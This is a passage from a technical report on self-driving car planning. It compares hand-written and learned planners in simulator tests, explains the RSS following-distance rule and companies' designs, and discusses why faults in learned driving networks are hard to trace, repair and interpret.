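To plan the motion, one method compares smooth candidate movements, and another optimises steering and acceleration over the next three seconds. A third keeps the path fixed and searches for a speed at each moment. The fourth compares the arcs the car could start driving within half a second.

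The tests covered 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into realistic camera images and inserts other cars. A run ends at the first collision, when the car leaves or completes its route, or after about 100 seconds. HUGSIM scores each run by multiplying the share of the route completed by an average score for safety, comfort and staying on the road, so a car cannot score well by standing still.

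UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven lower, though only six of the gains and two of the losses were more than twice their standard error. Hybrid A\* with optimised motion scored highest at 41.8, followed by RRT\* with the same optimisation at 41.0, and the weakest combination scored 26.2. Look had set the planners' cost weights and margins by random search on recorded data from nuScenes, so even these hand-written planners depended partly on data. It did not adjust those values for HUGSIM, so the gains did not come from tuning to the test.

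| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Difference and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving in the same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

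The textbook planners gain most on hazards that their methods handle explicitly. A standing car blocks squares on the search grid, so the path goes around it. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. For an oncoming car, the textbook planner compares its own position at each future moment with the car's forecast position. That comparison is useless if the forecast is wrong, and UniAD did not forecast that a car would turn towards the vehicle. In some of those scenes, UniAD's planner drove fast enough to get past before the other car arrived, while the textbook planner drove more slowly and was still in its way.

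Slower driving cannot account for most of the gains elsewhere. The textbook planner did drive more slowly, travelling at 2.2 metres per second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's planner. But the gain was only 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was much slower over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the two speeds were nearly equal.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 20, the textbook planner hit no car but did not finish the route. In the remaining 131, both planners hit a car, which could be due to bad perception, planning mistakes that both made, or situations that no planner could have escaped. Look did not repeat the runs with the true positions of the cars, which would have helped separate these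 causes.

The experiment covers one end-to-end model, first published in 2023. Its planner was only partly learned, because its final plan included the hand-written collision-avoidance step that increased road-edge crossings in the nuScenes tests. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so the result doesn't extend to pedestrians or cyclists. It also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which favours a planner that swings out around stationary cars. Many scenarios are variations of the same base scenes, so the standard errors are probably too small.

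Other learned systems scored higher than any of the sixteen. WA-JEPA, which uses its own perception, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Two more scored 48.7 and 54.7 on other versions of the test, so their scores are not directly comparable. The textbook planner that did best on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on ordinary nuPlan scenes, where a simpler one scored 90.0. Look's experiment is good evidence that UniAD's planner made poor use of the information from its perception, but not that hand-written planners beat the best learned ones.

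### Learned proposals and hand-written checks

The highest nuPlan scores that Look collected come from planners that combine learning with rules. Other researchers chose the hard scenes in this table because PDM-Closed did badly on them, so its low scores there are partly a result of that selection.

| Planner | Design | Ordinary scenes, replayed traffic | Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | Hard scenes, replayed traffic | Hard scenes, reacting traffic |
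|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| PLUTO | Learned and rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Diffusion Planner, with and without hand-written refinement. The refinement raised its score in every column, by 10.1 points on ordinary scenes with reacting traffic and by 12.8 on hard ones. CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, came within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed on ordinary scenes. The large advantage that rules had over learned planners in 2023 has therefore mostly disappeared, at least for planners that don't depend on imitation. All of these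 planners had perfect perception.

In a typical combination, the network proposes several paths and hand-written code tests them. Suppose the car is approaching the vehicle parked half in its lane, and the network proposes to pass at once, to edge out and wait, or to stop behind it. The code simulates the car moving along each path in small time steps and compares its outline with the forecast positions of other road users. If the car passes at once, its outline overlaps the oncoming car's after three seconds, so the code rejects that path. Edging out leaves the car's corner in the oncoming lane, so the code rejects that too, and the car stops behind the parked vehicle.

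If the code rejects every proposal, it needs a fallback that does not depend on the network, such as PDM-Closed's emergency stop. The fallback must also start early enough. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the code rejects the last proposal when a parked vehicle is 8 metres away, the car will hit it. Before accepting each new step, the code must therefore check that the car could still stop safely afterwards.

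### A formal rule for following distance

At Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned this idea into mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They based the rules on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules cover following another car, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding an accident when doing so would not cause another.

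For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*)

The formula assumes that the front car, travelling at *v*_f, suddenly brakes at up to *B*. The rear car, travelling at *v*_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

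Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the front car starts braking at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 5. It covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and another 44.1 while braking, and the front car stops in 25. The safe gap is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

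When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it will not hit the front car starts at the moment the gap becomes unsafe, when there is still just enough room for both cars to stop in the worst case the formula allows. So either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

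A learned planner can work within this rule because RSS does not depend on how the planner chooses its path. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes RSS more as a way to break safety into conditions that software can check than as a method of driving.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes harder than *B*, the rear car may hit it. Engineers can choose a higher *B*, but if they allow for a front car that stops instantly, the safe gap in the example grows to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to help set the values. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but the car may still be in one, because on a busy motorway it cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

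### Positions of five companies

Most of the companies that explain their designs in detail now say they combine learned driving with explicit limits, though they disagree about how much structure to keep. Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors (GM), explains the company's position in *Compound AI*. He says guardrails around a single network make it safer but leave it hard to interpret and validate. GM therefore adds perception outputs that people can read, such as tracked objects and a map. Both the path generator and the guardrails can use these outputs. The guardrails apply limits based on physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal claims this design also needs less data than a pure end-to-end system, but he gives no measurements.

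Mobileye uses the same name for its approach. Its *Compound AI* (2025) says that RSS contains safety principles that "don't need to be learned". Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz compare this with ChatGPT, which can write a short program to multiply two large numbers instead of predicting the answer. Stopping distance is well suited to calculation too, because engineers know the formula. The comparison offers little guidance on how to respond to a hesitant pedestrian, because there is no formula for that.

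Waymo runs a separate check on every proposed path and calls it non-negotiable for driverless service at scale. Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. Waymo says the check tests paths against physical limits and traffic law, but also calls it "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a list of hand-written rules. The readable objects in Waymo's jointly trained model help validate paths while the car is driving.

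Tesla and Wayve promote the simplicity of a single network. Understanding AI reports that Wayve, like Tesla, bases its case for this design on the bitter lesson. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, contrasts it with the "classical robotics approach" of dividing the task into parts and largely engineering them by hand. But Wayve has also described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which it trains with the help of simulation and which could use additional types of sensor. This sounds like a second learned component rather than a hand-written check, though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Elluswamy's description of Tesla's network leaves open whether any hand-written code checks the network's output.

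The labels "compound" and "end-to-end" help little in comparing these designs. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz for Mobileye's investors, classifies Waymo and Mobileye as compound systems and Tesla as end-to-end, but Waymo says it trains its own model end to end.

### Whether a check has the same weaknesses

The main objection to hand-written checks is that they depend on the same perception as the planner. If the software estimates that the car ahead is 32 metres away when it is 26, the gap will pass a rule that requires at least 29. If the software misses the car altogether, the rule has no distance to test. Mobileye distinguishes failures of perception from failures of driving policy, and the RSS proof covers only driving policy. Look's 131 shared crashes do not show how much a better planner could achieve with perception like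 UniAD's.

Engineers can address this by giving the check its own perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems to detect any object, and Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a plan to develop two completely separate self-driving systems. Suppose each subsystem misses one object in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one object in 100 million. But if the second subsystem also misses 1% of the objects the first one misses, perhaps because of fog, both miss one in a million, 100 times as many.

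A second subsystem can also add false alarms, because a car that brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle will brake for false alarms from both. Independent perception is still the best answer to the objection, but a company has to measure how often the subsystems fail together and how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

The other part of the objection is that someone has to write the check, which brings back the problem of listing every driving condition in advance. This problem is less serious for a check than for a planner, because a check has to specify only the conditions that every acceptable path must meet, not a good response to every situation. For example, the same following-distance rule applies to a lorry, a taxi and a hearse.

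But some bad paths meet all of those conditions. A car that drives past the construction worker's stop sign at low speed, with plenty of room, breaks no rule about distance. Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane is similar. In these cases the car depends on what the network has learned. A strict check can also reject the right path. If it forbids crossing a solid line, the car will stay behind a crashed lorry even when a police officer waves it across. An engineer can add an exception for police officers, but then the list of rules starts to grow again.

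In *Driving The Long Tail*, Mobileye's leaders Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) now claim that the long tail of rare situations is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Their tool, Meteor, uses a vision-language model to examine a driving network's failures. It might suggest, for example, that the network overlooks pedestrians whose legs are out of sight. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, such as ones where a car's bonnet hides a pedestrian's feet, and tests whether the network does significantly worse on them than on average. If it does, the scenes go into the training data. Where recordings are too scarce, another model generates artificial scenes.

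Rare scenes barely affect the average error over all scenes, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead minimise the largest average error in any named type of scene. By that measure, a network that always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist has a failure rate of 100%, even if such a rider appears in only one scene in a million.

If Meteor works as they describe, engineers no longer have to think of each type of scene themselves or write a response to it. But they published no failure rates from before and after its use. Meteor also starts from failures in the training data, so it can't examine a type of scene that has never caused a recorded failure. Most of their examples concern recognising things, not deciding what to do about them.

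## Why faults in learned driving are hard to trace and repair

Mobileye's Meteor is meant to find the scenes that a network handles badly, but finding them is only the start of a repair. To debug software, engineers reproduce a fault, locate the part of the software that caused it, explain why that part went wrong, repair it, and check that the repair broke nothing else. All five steps become harder when a network replaces a hand-written planner.

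### A car that brakes late

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second comes up behind a loaded truck climbing a hill at 10. The car starts to brake only 40 metres behind the truck. To match the truck's speed with 10 metres to spare, it has to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, which throws the passengers forward.

Suppose a car with a hand-written planner brakes too late for a truck. The car's log lists the positions and speeds that the perception system passed to the planner. An engineer feeds these numbers to the same version of the planner and gets the same late braking. The logged measurements of the truck were correct from 150 metres away, so the fault is in the planner. The engineer finds a rule in it that starts braking when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. The car was closing on the truck at 20 metres per second, so it started braking only 40 metres away. Whoever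 chose the threshold was probably thinking of city traffic, where cars close on each other more slowly.

The engineer changes the 2 to a 4. Braking now starts at 80 metres and needs a deceleration of only 2.9 metres per second squared. The engineer can predict side effects, such as earlier braking for a car that is about to turn off the road. Code that does not use the threshold will still give the same output for the same input. The engineer adds the truck scene to the test set to catch any later version that brakes late there, and runs all the other tests.

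Chen and colleagues list ease of debugging as a benefit of separate modules. But a hand-written planner makes debugging easier only if the fault is in the planner. If the perception network had reported the truck in the wrong lane, the engineer would still have to debug that network.

### The same fault in a learned planner

Now suppose one network turns camera video into motion. To make the fault recur, engineers need the video, probably many seconds of it, because the network's output also depends on earlier images. They also need the network's exact weights and, for a diffusion planner, the random numbers it started from. With all of these, they can usually reproduce the late braking.

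To test a repair, though, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which the cars behind react to the earlier braking and the simulator generates new camera images. If the simulated truck looks slightly wrong, the fault may disappear for that reason alone. Testing a hand-written planner also requires traffic that reacts, but the simulator only has to supply new positions and speeds.

Locating the fault is harder still, because no single weight causes it. The late braking results from millions of multiplications and additions, and many of the same weights also help the car keep its lane or wait at a light. Changing a weight to make the car brake sooner would therefore also affect how it drives in other scenes. Readable outputs narrow the search. If the network also outputs the truck's correct distance and speed, the error probably arose after it recognised the truck, though the planning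 part may rely on learned codes that don't match the objects in the output. Engineers can also swap in another planner to separate planning errors from perception errors, or examine what the network represents.

Several explanations may fit the same late braking.

| Possible cause | How it delays the braking | How engineers could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Few recordings show a car closing on a truck at 20 metres per second | Count such recordings, and test whether the fault fades at more common closing speeds |
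| Wrong labels | The labelling software placed distant trucks too far away | Compare the labels with lidar measurements |
| A shortcut | The network brakes when the vehicle ahead shows brake lights, and a truck labouring uphill shows none | Add brake lights to the truck in simulation |
| A poor objective | The reward takes off more points for lost time than for hard braking | Use the reward to score a path that brakes early |

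More than one of these explanations can be true, and a successful repair doesn't show which ones are. Suppose engineers add 5,000 correctly labelled recordings of drivers slowing early behind trucks, and the fault goes away. The original data may have lacked such examples. Or the network may have relied on brake lights, a shortcut that the new recordings contradict for trucks. In the second case, the car may still brake late behind a slow tractor.

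Repairs are slow. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes the usual process. Product managers receive reports of failures and specify what data they need, a data team collects and labels similar scenes, and engineers retrain the network. According to the paper, this often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. If the car has a hand-written check, engineers can more quickly make it reject any path that leaves less than 4 seconds to collision, but this brings back the hand-written rule and its need for exceptions.

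Retraining can change any of a car's driving behaviour, so engineers have to check all of it again. A company that retrains its cars to stop for school buses, for example, also has to check whether they now stop for other yellow vehicles. How companies organise these checks is mostly unknown, and Chen and colleagues note that little information is public about version control and unit testing (automatic tests of small parts of a program) for end-to-end systems.

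### Four meanings of "black box"

People often explain these difficulties by calling the network a black box, but they can mean at least four things by it.

A company may keep its driving software secret, whether the software is learned or hand-written. Outsiders couldn't read Tesla's 300,000 lines of C++, for example. But publishing a network doesn't make it understandable. UniAD is open source, so anyone can inspect its weights, but inspecting them doesn't reveal why its planner drove into standing cars in Look's tests.

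A learned driving system may be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Large hand-written programs are too, because no engineer can keep 300,000 lines in mind.

The system's parts may have no meaning in human terms. An engineer can look up what Autoware's clearance of 0.7 metres is for, but a weight of 0.7 inside a network has no such description. This problem mainly affects networks, although some hand-written planners also contain numbers that nobody chose for a reason, such as the cost weights that Look set by random search.

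Finally, the system's behaviour may be hard to predict. Hand-written programs also have this problem when their parts interact in ways nobody thought through. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Engineers can also predict some of a network's behaviour without understanding how the network works. If it has stopped at 100,000 varied red lights, it will very probably stop at the next one.

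Secrecy, size and unpredictability also affect large hand-written programs, which is a good objection to treating opacity as a special fault of neural networks. A planner that engineers have patched for ten years may be very hard to debug. But engineers can repair a large program without understanding all of it, because named values and separate functions let them follow one number from the log to the line that used it. Neural networks lack this structure and still have the other problems. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, argue that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and further ones specific to machine learning.

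### Entanglement

Another problem is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained system mixes its inputs together, so changing one input may alter how much weight the system learns to give all the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

The effect appears even in a planner with only two weights. Suppose it brakes at *a* × closing speed + *b* × brake light, where brake light is 1 if the vehicle ahead has its brake lights on and 0 otherwise. It learns from two recordings. In one, the car closes at 10 metres per second on a vehicle with its brake lights on, and the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. In the other, the vehicle ahead has its brake lights on but the closing speed is still zero, and the driver brakes at 2. Training sets *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, which fits both recordings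 exactly. Behind the truck, with a closing speed of 20 and no brake lights, this planner brakes at only 2, although a good driver would brake at 4.

An engineer adds the truck recording and retrains. The total squared error is now smallest at *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 1.56. The car brakes at about 3.8 behind the truck, so the repair has nearly worked. But when a vehicle ahead switches on its brake lights, the car now brakes at 1.56 instead of 2, even though the engineer didn't change the brake-light recording. A network with millions of weights could fit all three recordings exactly, but retraining could still change its behaviour in scenes between them, and the engineer doesn't choose which scenes are affected.

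Improving one part can also make the whole system worse. Suppose the perception system has always placed trucks 10 metres too far away. A planner trained on its output learns to start braking when the reported distance is 50 metres, which is really 40. If engineers then correct the perception system, the car starts braking 10 metres earlier. Sculley and colleagues warn of this kind of silent correction. Engineers may also have tuned a threshold in a hand-written planner to suit the faulty measurement, but they can find that threshold and change it.

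Sculley and colleagues suggest two ways to limit entanglement. Engineers can train separate models and combine their outputs, but improving one model may make the combined output worse if its remaining errors resemble those of the other models. They can also monitor each category of input separately for changes. For a car, this could mean reporting separate results for trucks, cyclists and night driving instead of one average.

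### Regressions between versions

A driving system's average failure rate can fall even as the system starts to fail in scenes it used to handle. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 80. The new version may have fixed 60 scenes and broken 40. Half of its failures would then be regressions, scenes that the old version handled correctly, and the car would drive worse for a customer whose daily route includes one of them.

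If a new version of a driving model is tested on 10,000 scenes, it might pass 60 that the old version failed and fail 40 that the old version passed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls the 40 new failures negative flips. Their share of all test cases is the negative flip rate, here 0.4%. Only the 100 scenes whose result changed provide evidence about which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur about 6% of the time. These counts also don't measure severity. The new version might have fixed 60 needless hesitations and introduced 40 near misses with cyclists.

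Some regressions would happen even without new data. Yan and colleagues compared two photograph-recognition networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences were equally common in both directions, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

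Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured regressions in the driving of two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive the positions of objects instead of camera images. They updated each planner on seven groups of recordings, one after another, and repeated this 12 times with different training methods, orders and random numbers. Then they tested the results in closed loop on 56 scenes of 20 seconds each. To pass, the car had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road, keep to the permitted direction and make at least a little progress.

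The original PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenes, which gave it 384 starting passes across the 12 series of updates. It lost 146 of these (38%) and gained 56 others. In the main experiment, an average update changed the result in 26% to 29% of the scenes outside the group it was meant to teach. The pass rate in those scenes fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because many of the changes cancelled out.

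Training on one group of recordings, labelled "stationary", caused most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. When the researchers trained on this group last, the planner's paths in the other six groups ended up an average of 8.2 metres further from the human drivers' paths. The damage was about twice as large as when they retrained every weight, even though they had frozen the original weights and trained only small added networks, which might seem a safe way to preserve old behaviour. The planner failed 28 of the 48 tests it had previously passed, and passed 2 it had previously failed.

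Mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group, a method called replay, prevented nearly all of this damage. The planner lost one pass and gained two. Replay could not help when the harmful group came first, because the researchers had not yet stored any examples.

None of the 24 series of updates measurably improved on the original planner in closed loop. Some of the updates would still have passed open-loop tests. In 6 of PlanTF's 12 series, the final version's paths were closer to the human drivers' paths than the original's were, but all 6 final versions scored lower than the original in closed loop.

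These numbers probably overstate the regressions that a careful company would see. Training on one group at a time encourages a network to forget the others. When Li and colleagues trained on all seven groups together, they recovered much of the loss, although the planners still scored no higher than the originals. Chance also affected the results, since two series that differed only in their random numbers disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Still, the results are good evidence that testing an update only on the scenes it was meant to fix is not enough.

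Too much training can have a similar effect. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation and got the best results after two rounds. With more rounds, the success rate fell from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

### Training that preserves old successes

Engineers can penalise regressions during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old network's output, and multiplied the penalty by α + β × (1 if the old answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). A large β makes the penalty much heavier where the old network was right. In their experiment with photographs, a version of this method cut the negative flip rate (the share of images that the old network got right and the new one got wrong) from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut it further,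 to 1.7%, but required 187 million weights instead of 12 million.

This is harder to do for driving because a scene rarely has one right answer. The old planner may have passed a parked car safely but too slowly, and engineers would have to decide whether the new one should copy that. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other methods that keep the old model running and, case by case, choose between the two outputs or blend them. Blending two good plans can produce a bad one, however, and the car would need enough computing power to run both models.

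Retraining on the old and new data together is not enough to prevent regressions. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this ordinary approach still produces a high negative flip rate in classification. Replay, copying the old network and testing each type of scene separately all reduce the risk, but none guarantees that a particular behaviour will survive.

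### Tracing a fault to its training examples

In a hand-written planner, engineers can often find out who changed a threshold and why. The nearest equivalent for a network is to find the training examples that caused the fault. The exact method is to remove one example, retrain the network, and see whether the car still brakes late. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this computationally infeasible in most cases. Waymo's scaling study used up to 541 million examples. If each retraining took one day, testing every example in turn would take about 1.5 million years.

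Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They calculate how the error in one test scene would change if training gave slightly more importance to one example:

influence = −*g*_test × *H*⁻¹ × *g*_train

Here *g*_train measures how the error on the training example changes with each weight, and *g*_test does the same for the test scene. *H* measures how sharply the average training error curves around the present weights. Suppose a network has only one weight, *g*_train is 2, *H* is 4 and *g*_test is −3. Giving the example one more unit of importance lowers the weight by 2/4, or 0.5. The error in the test scene rises by 3 for each unit the weight falls, so it rises by 1.5, which means the example makes the fault worse.

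*H* needs an entry for every pair of weights. For the largest network in Waymo's study, which had 118 million weights, that would be about 14 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate.

In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied such an approximation to 208,413 artificial driving examples. They considered only the weights that produce the path, and compressed the calculations by random projection, which replaces a very long list of numbers with a much shorter one. For each example, they estimated how much it would help a particular planner drive well.

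To test the estimates, they sorted the examples into five equal groups by value and retrained the planner DiffusionDrive with one group removed at a time. Its score with all the examples was 84.3 out of 100. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, and removing any other group lowered it. The method had correctly identified the harmful groups. But each group contained more than 41,000 examples, so the test doesn't show that the method could find the few recordings behind one case of late braking.

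The values also depended on the planner. When Xu and colleagues ranked the same examples for three planners, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.03 to 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order. A recording that harms one planner may therefore help another, and engineers who clean their data for one design may have to redo the cleaning when they change the design. The rankings might be more similar for successive versions of the same design.

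The study provides more evidence of regressions. Compared with training on real data alone, adding all the artificial examples raised the average score of all three planners but lowered the score in 32%, 45% and 51% of the test scenes. When the researchers added only the most valuable quarter of the examples, scores fell in 12% to 13% of the scenes. They note that their method relies on a local approximation and that they tested it only on artificial examples.

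Other work gives reasons for caution about tracing faults in large networks. The theory assumes that training has settled at a point where the error curves upwards in every direction, but *Under the Influence* (2026) says that neural networks usually violate such assumptions. It also says that the estimates are very sensitive to random differences between training runs and tend to miss the effects of groups of training examples. For instance, 200 nearly identical recordings might all show drivers braking late behind trucks. Removing any one changes almost nothing, because the network still learns the habit from the other 199, so each recording looks harmless even though removing all 200 might cure the fault.

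*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate for larger networks. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that their estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

Engineers can run a more exact experiment with reinforcement learning if they have kept a complete log of the training. *D'BEAST* (2026) replays such a log and leaves out either one update or only the penalty that came with it. This could show whether a particular simulated crash taught the car to brake. Each question still requires its own replay, and engineers have to know which crash to test.

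Even a perfect list of the training recordings that caused a fault would not fully explain it. The list might contain 200 clips of cars following trucks uphill, and engineers would still have to work out whether the network had learned to brake late, ignore trucks or wait for brake lights.

### Automatic repair with CorrectAD

Ma and colleagues built CorrectAD to try to automate the whole process, from diagnosis to retraining. It starts with a recording in which the network's planned path would hit something, and draws the network's detections, forecasts and plan onto the images. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather. The researchers derived these categories from experts' explanations of 27 failures. GPT-4o also describes the cause in more detail and writes a request for training data, such as "dimly lit scenes with unclear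 road markings".

The software searches the existing recordings for scenes that match the request and takes their layouts, including the positions of vehicles and lanes. A video generator called DriveSora produces new camera footage from these layouts. The positions of the objects are already known, so nobody has to label them. Engineers then retrain the planner on the old and new data, look for remaining failures and repeat the process.

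The paper reports that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes and 49.8% on the company's private dataset, and that collision rates fell by 39% and 27%. In these open-loop tests, a collision means that the planned path overlaps the recorded position of a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier.

The figure of 62.5% appears beside a table that follows UniAD's failures through three rounds of repair.

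| Round | Failures left over from the previous round | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The total fell from 22 to 14, a reduction of 36%. The source of the 62.5% figure is unclear, since 62.5% of 22 is not a whole number. It equals 10 out of 16, but that is the share of the second round's failures that remained after the third, not the share that CorrectAD corrected. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the 49.8% either. In every round in the table, the method removed more failures than it added, although the number of new failures grew from one to four.

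A comparison within the paper is better evidence that the diagnosis helped. The original UniAD had an average collision rate of 0.31%. Duplicating random training examples raised it to 0.35%, and generating video without the diagnosis left it at 0.31%. Using the diagnosis without DriveSora lowered it to 0.29%, and using both lowered it to 0.19%. Targeted new data therefore helped more than extra data alone, at least in this open-loop test.

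But the diagnoses may not describe what went wrong inside the network. For one failure in the rain, the explanations from the expert, CorrectAD and a simpler method all mentioned a slippery road. In an open-loop test, the car never drives the planned path, so a slippery road cannot have made that path hit anything, though poor visibility could have. Training on more rainy scenes might still help, but that wouldn't show that the explanation was right.

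On NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, CorrectAD raised a different planner's score from 83.8 to 84.7. A similar repair in closed loop also brought a small gain. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) retrained Diffusion Planner on generated dangerous scenes mixed with its old training data. The planner's failure rate on such scenes fell from 36.8% to 34.0%. Training on 101 scenes from a different generator, repeated so that they made up the same share of the data, raised the failure rate.

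## Methods for looking inside a learned driving system

CorrectAD's diagnoses came from a second model that examined pictures of the planner's output. Interpretability methods examine the driving network itself to find out what it represents and what its output depends on. They can mark the parts of an image that affected a plan, display the objects the network has detected, or break its internal activity into features that people can name. Some newer models also write out reasons for their driving, which engineers can read and test.

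To repair the car that brakes late behind a truck, engineers need to know what causes the delay. Something inside the network is a cause if changing only that changes the braking. Otherwise it may only accompany the braking, like the dashboard light that came on whenever the human driver braked.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a camera image according to how much it contributed to the network's output. To calculate these contributions, a program can start with an output, such as the score of the chosen path, and divide it among the numbers in the previous layer in proportion to how much each contributed. If a score of 8 came from two numbers that contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The program then divides these shares in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

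Suppose the heat map for the late-braking scene has a bright patch on the truck. Those pixels affected the plan, but the map doesn't show how the network interpreted them. Missing examples, wrong labels, a brake-light shortcut and a poor reward could all produce the same patch. If the patch covers only the truck's brake lights, the shortcut is a more likely cause, and engineers can test for it by switching the lights on in simulation.

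Motzkus and Bernhard used heat maps in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) but warn that they can mislead. A network may respond to the weather or the layout of the whole scene, which have no single place in the image. It may also respond to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image at all. In one planner they studied, the design of the image-processing layers could produce a bright patch in the centre of the picture that hid the real signal.

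Removing an input is better evidence of whether a system uses it than colouring it by importance. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from iPad, a research planner, the internal activity they were measuring did not change. They also found that the camera had no measurable effect on the output, so iPad had apparently learned to plan without it. They suggest either leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the network has to use it. In a similar test, Holtz and colleagues hid the outer cells of their planner's grid, and the driving improved.

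### Readable outputs

Many learned systems also output the objects they detect, or an occupancy grid, which is an overhead map showing the probability that each small square is occupied. As with the late-braking car, these outputs narrow the search for a fault, but the planner may not have used them.

SMTS, a small research planner that Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built for *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, has an output of this kind, a map of the estimated distance to everything in the image. Learning to produce the map during training encouraged the image-processing part of SMTS to preserve geometric information. But the part that plans the path reads the processed image, not the finished map. An accurate map therefore shows that the information was available, not whether it affected the path. Such outputs can be misleading, since VAD, the planner from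 the nuScenes tests, detected no objects when given blank images, yet its path barely changed.

Readable outputs are more informative if the planner has to use them to choose a path. GTRS, the other planner that Motzkus and Bernhard studied, gives each candidate path separate scores for progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. If GTRS picks a path through a red light, engineers can check whether the traffic-light score was high. However, the score is also at its maximum when the scene has no traffic light, so a high score could mean a green light, no light or a red light that the network missed. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners score violations instead, so that engineers can trace a high score to something in the scene.

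### Sparse autoencoders

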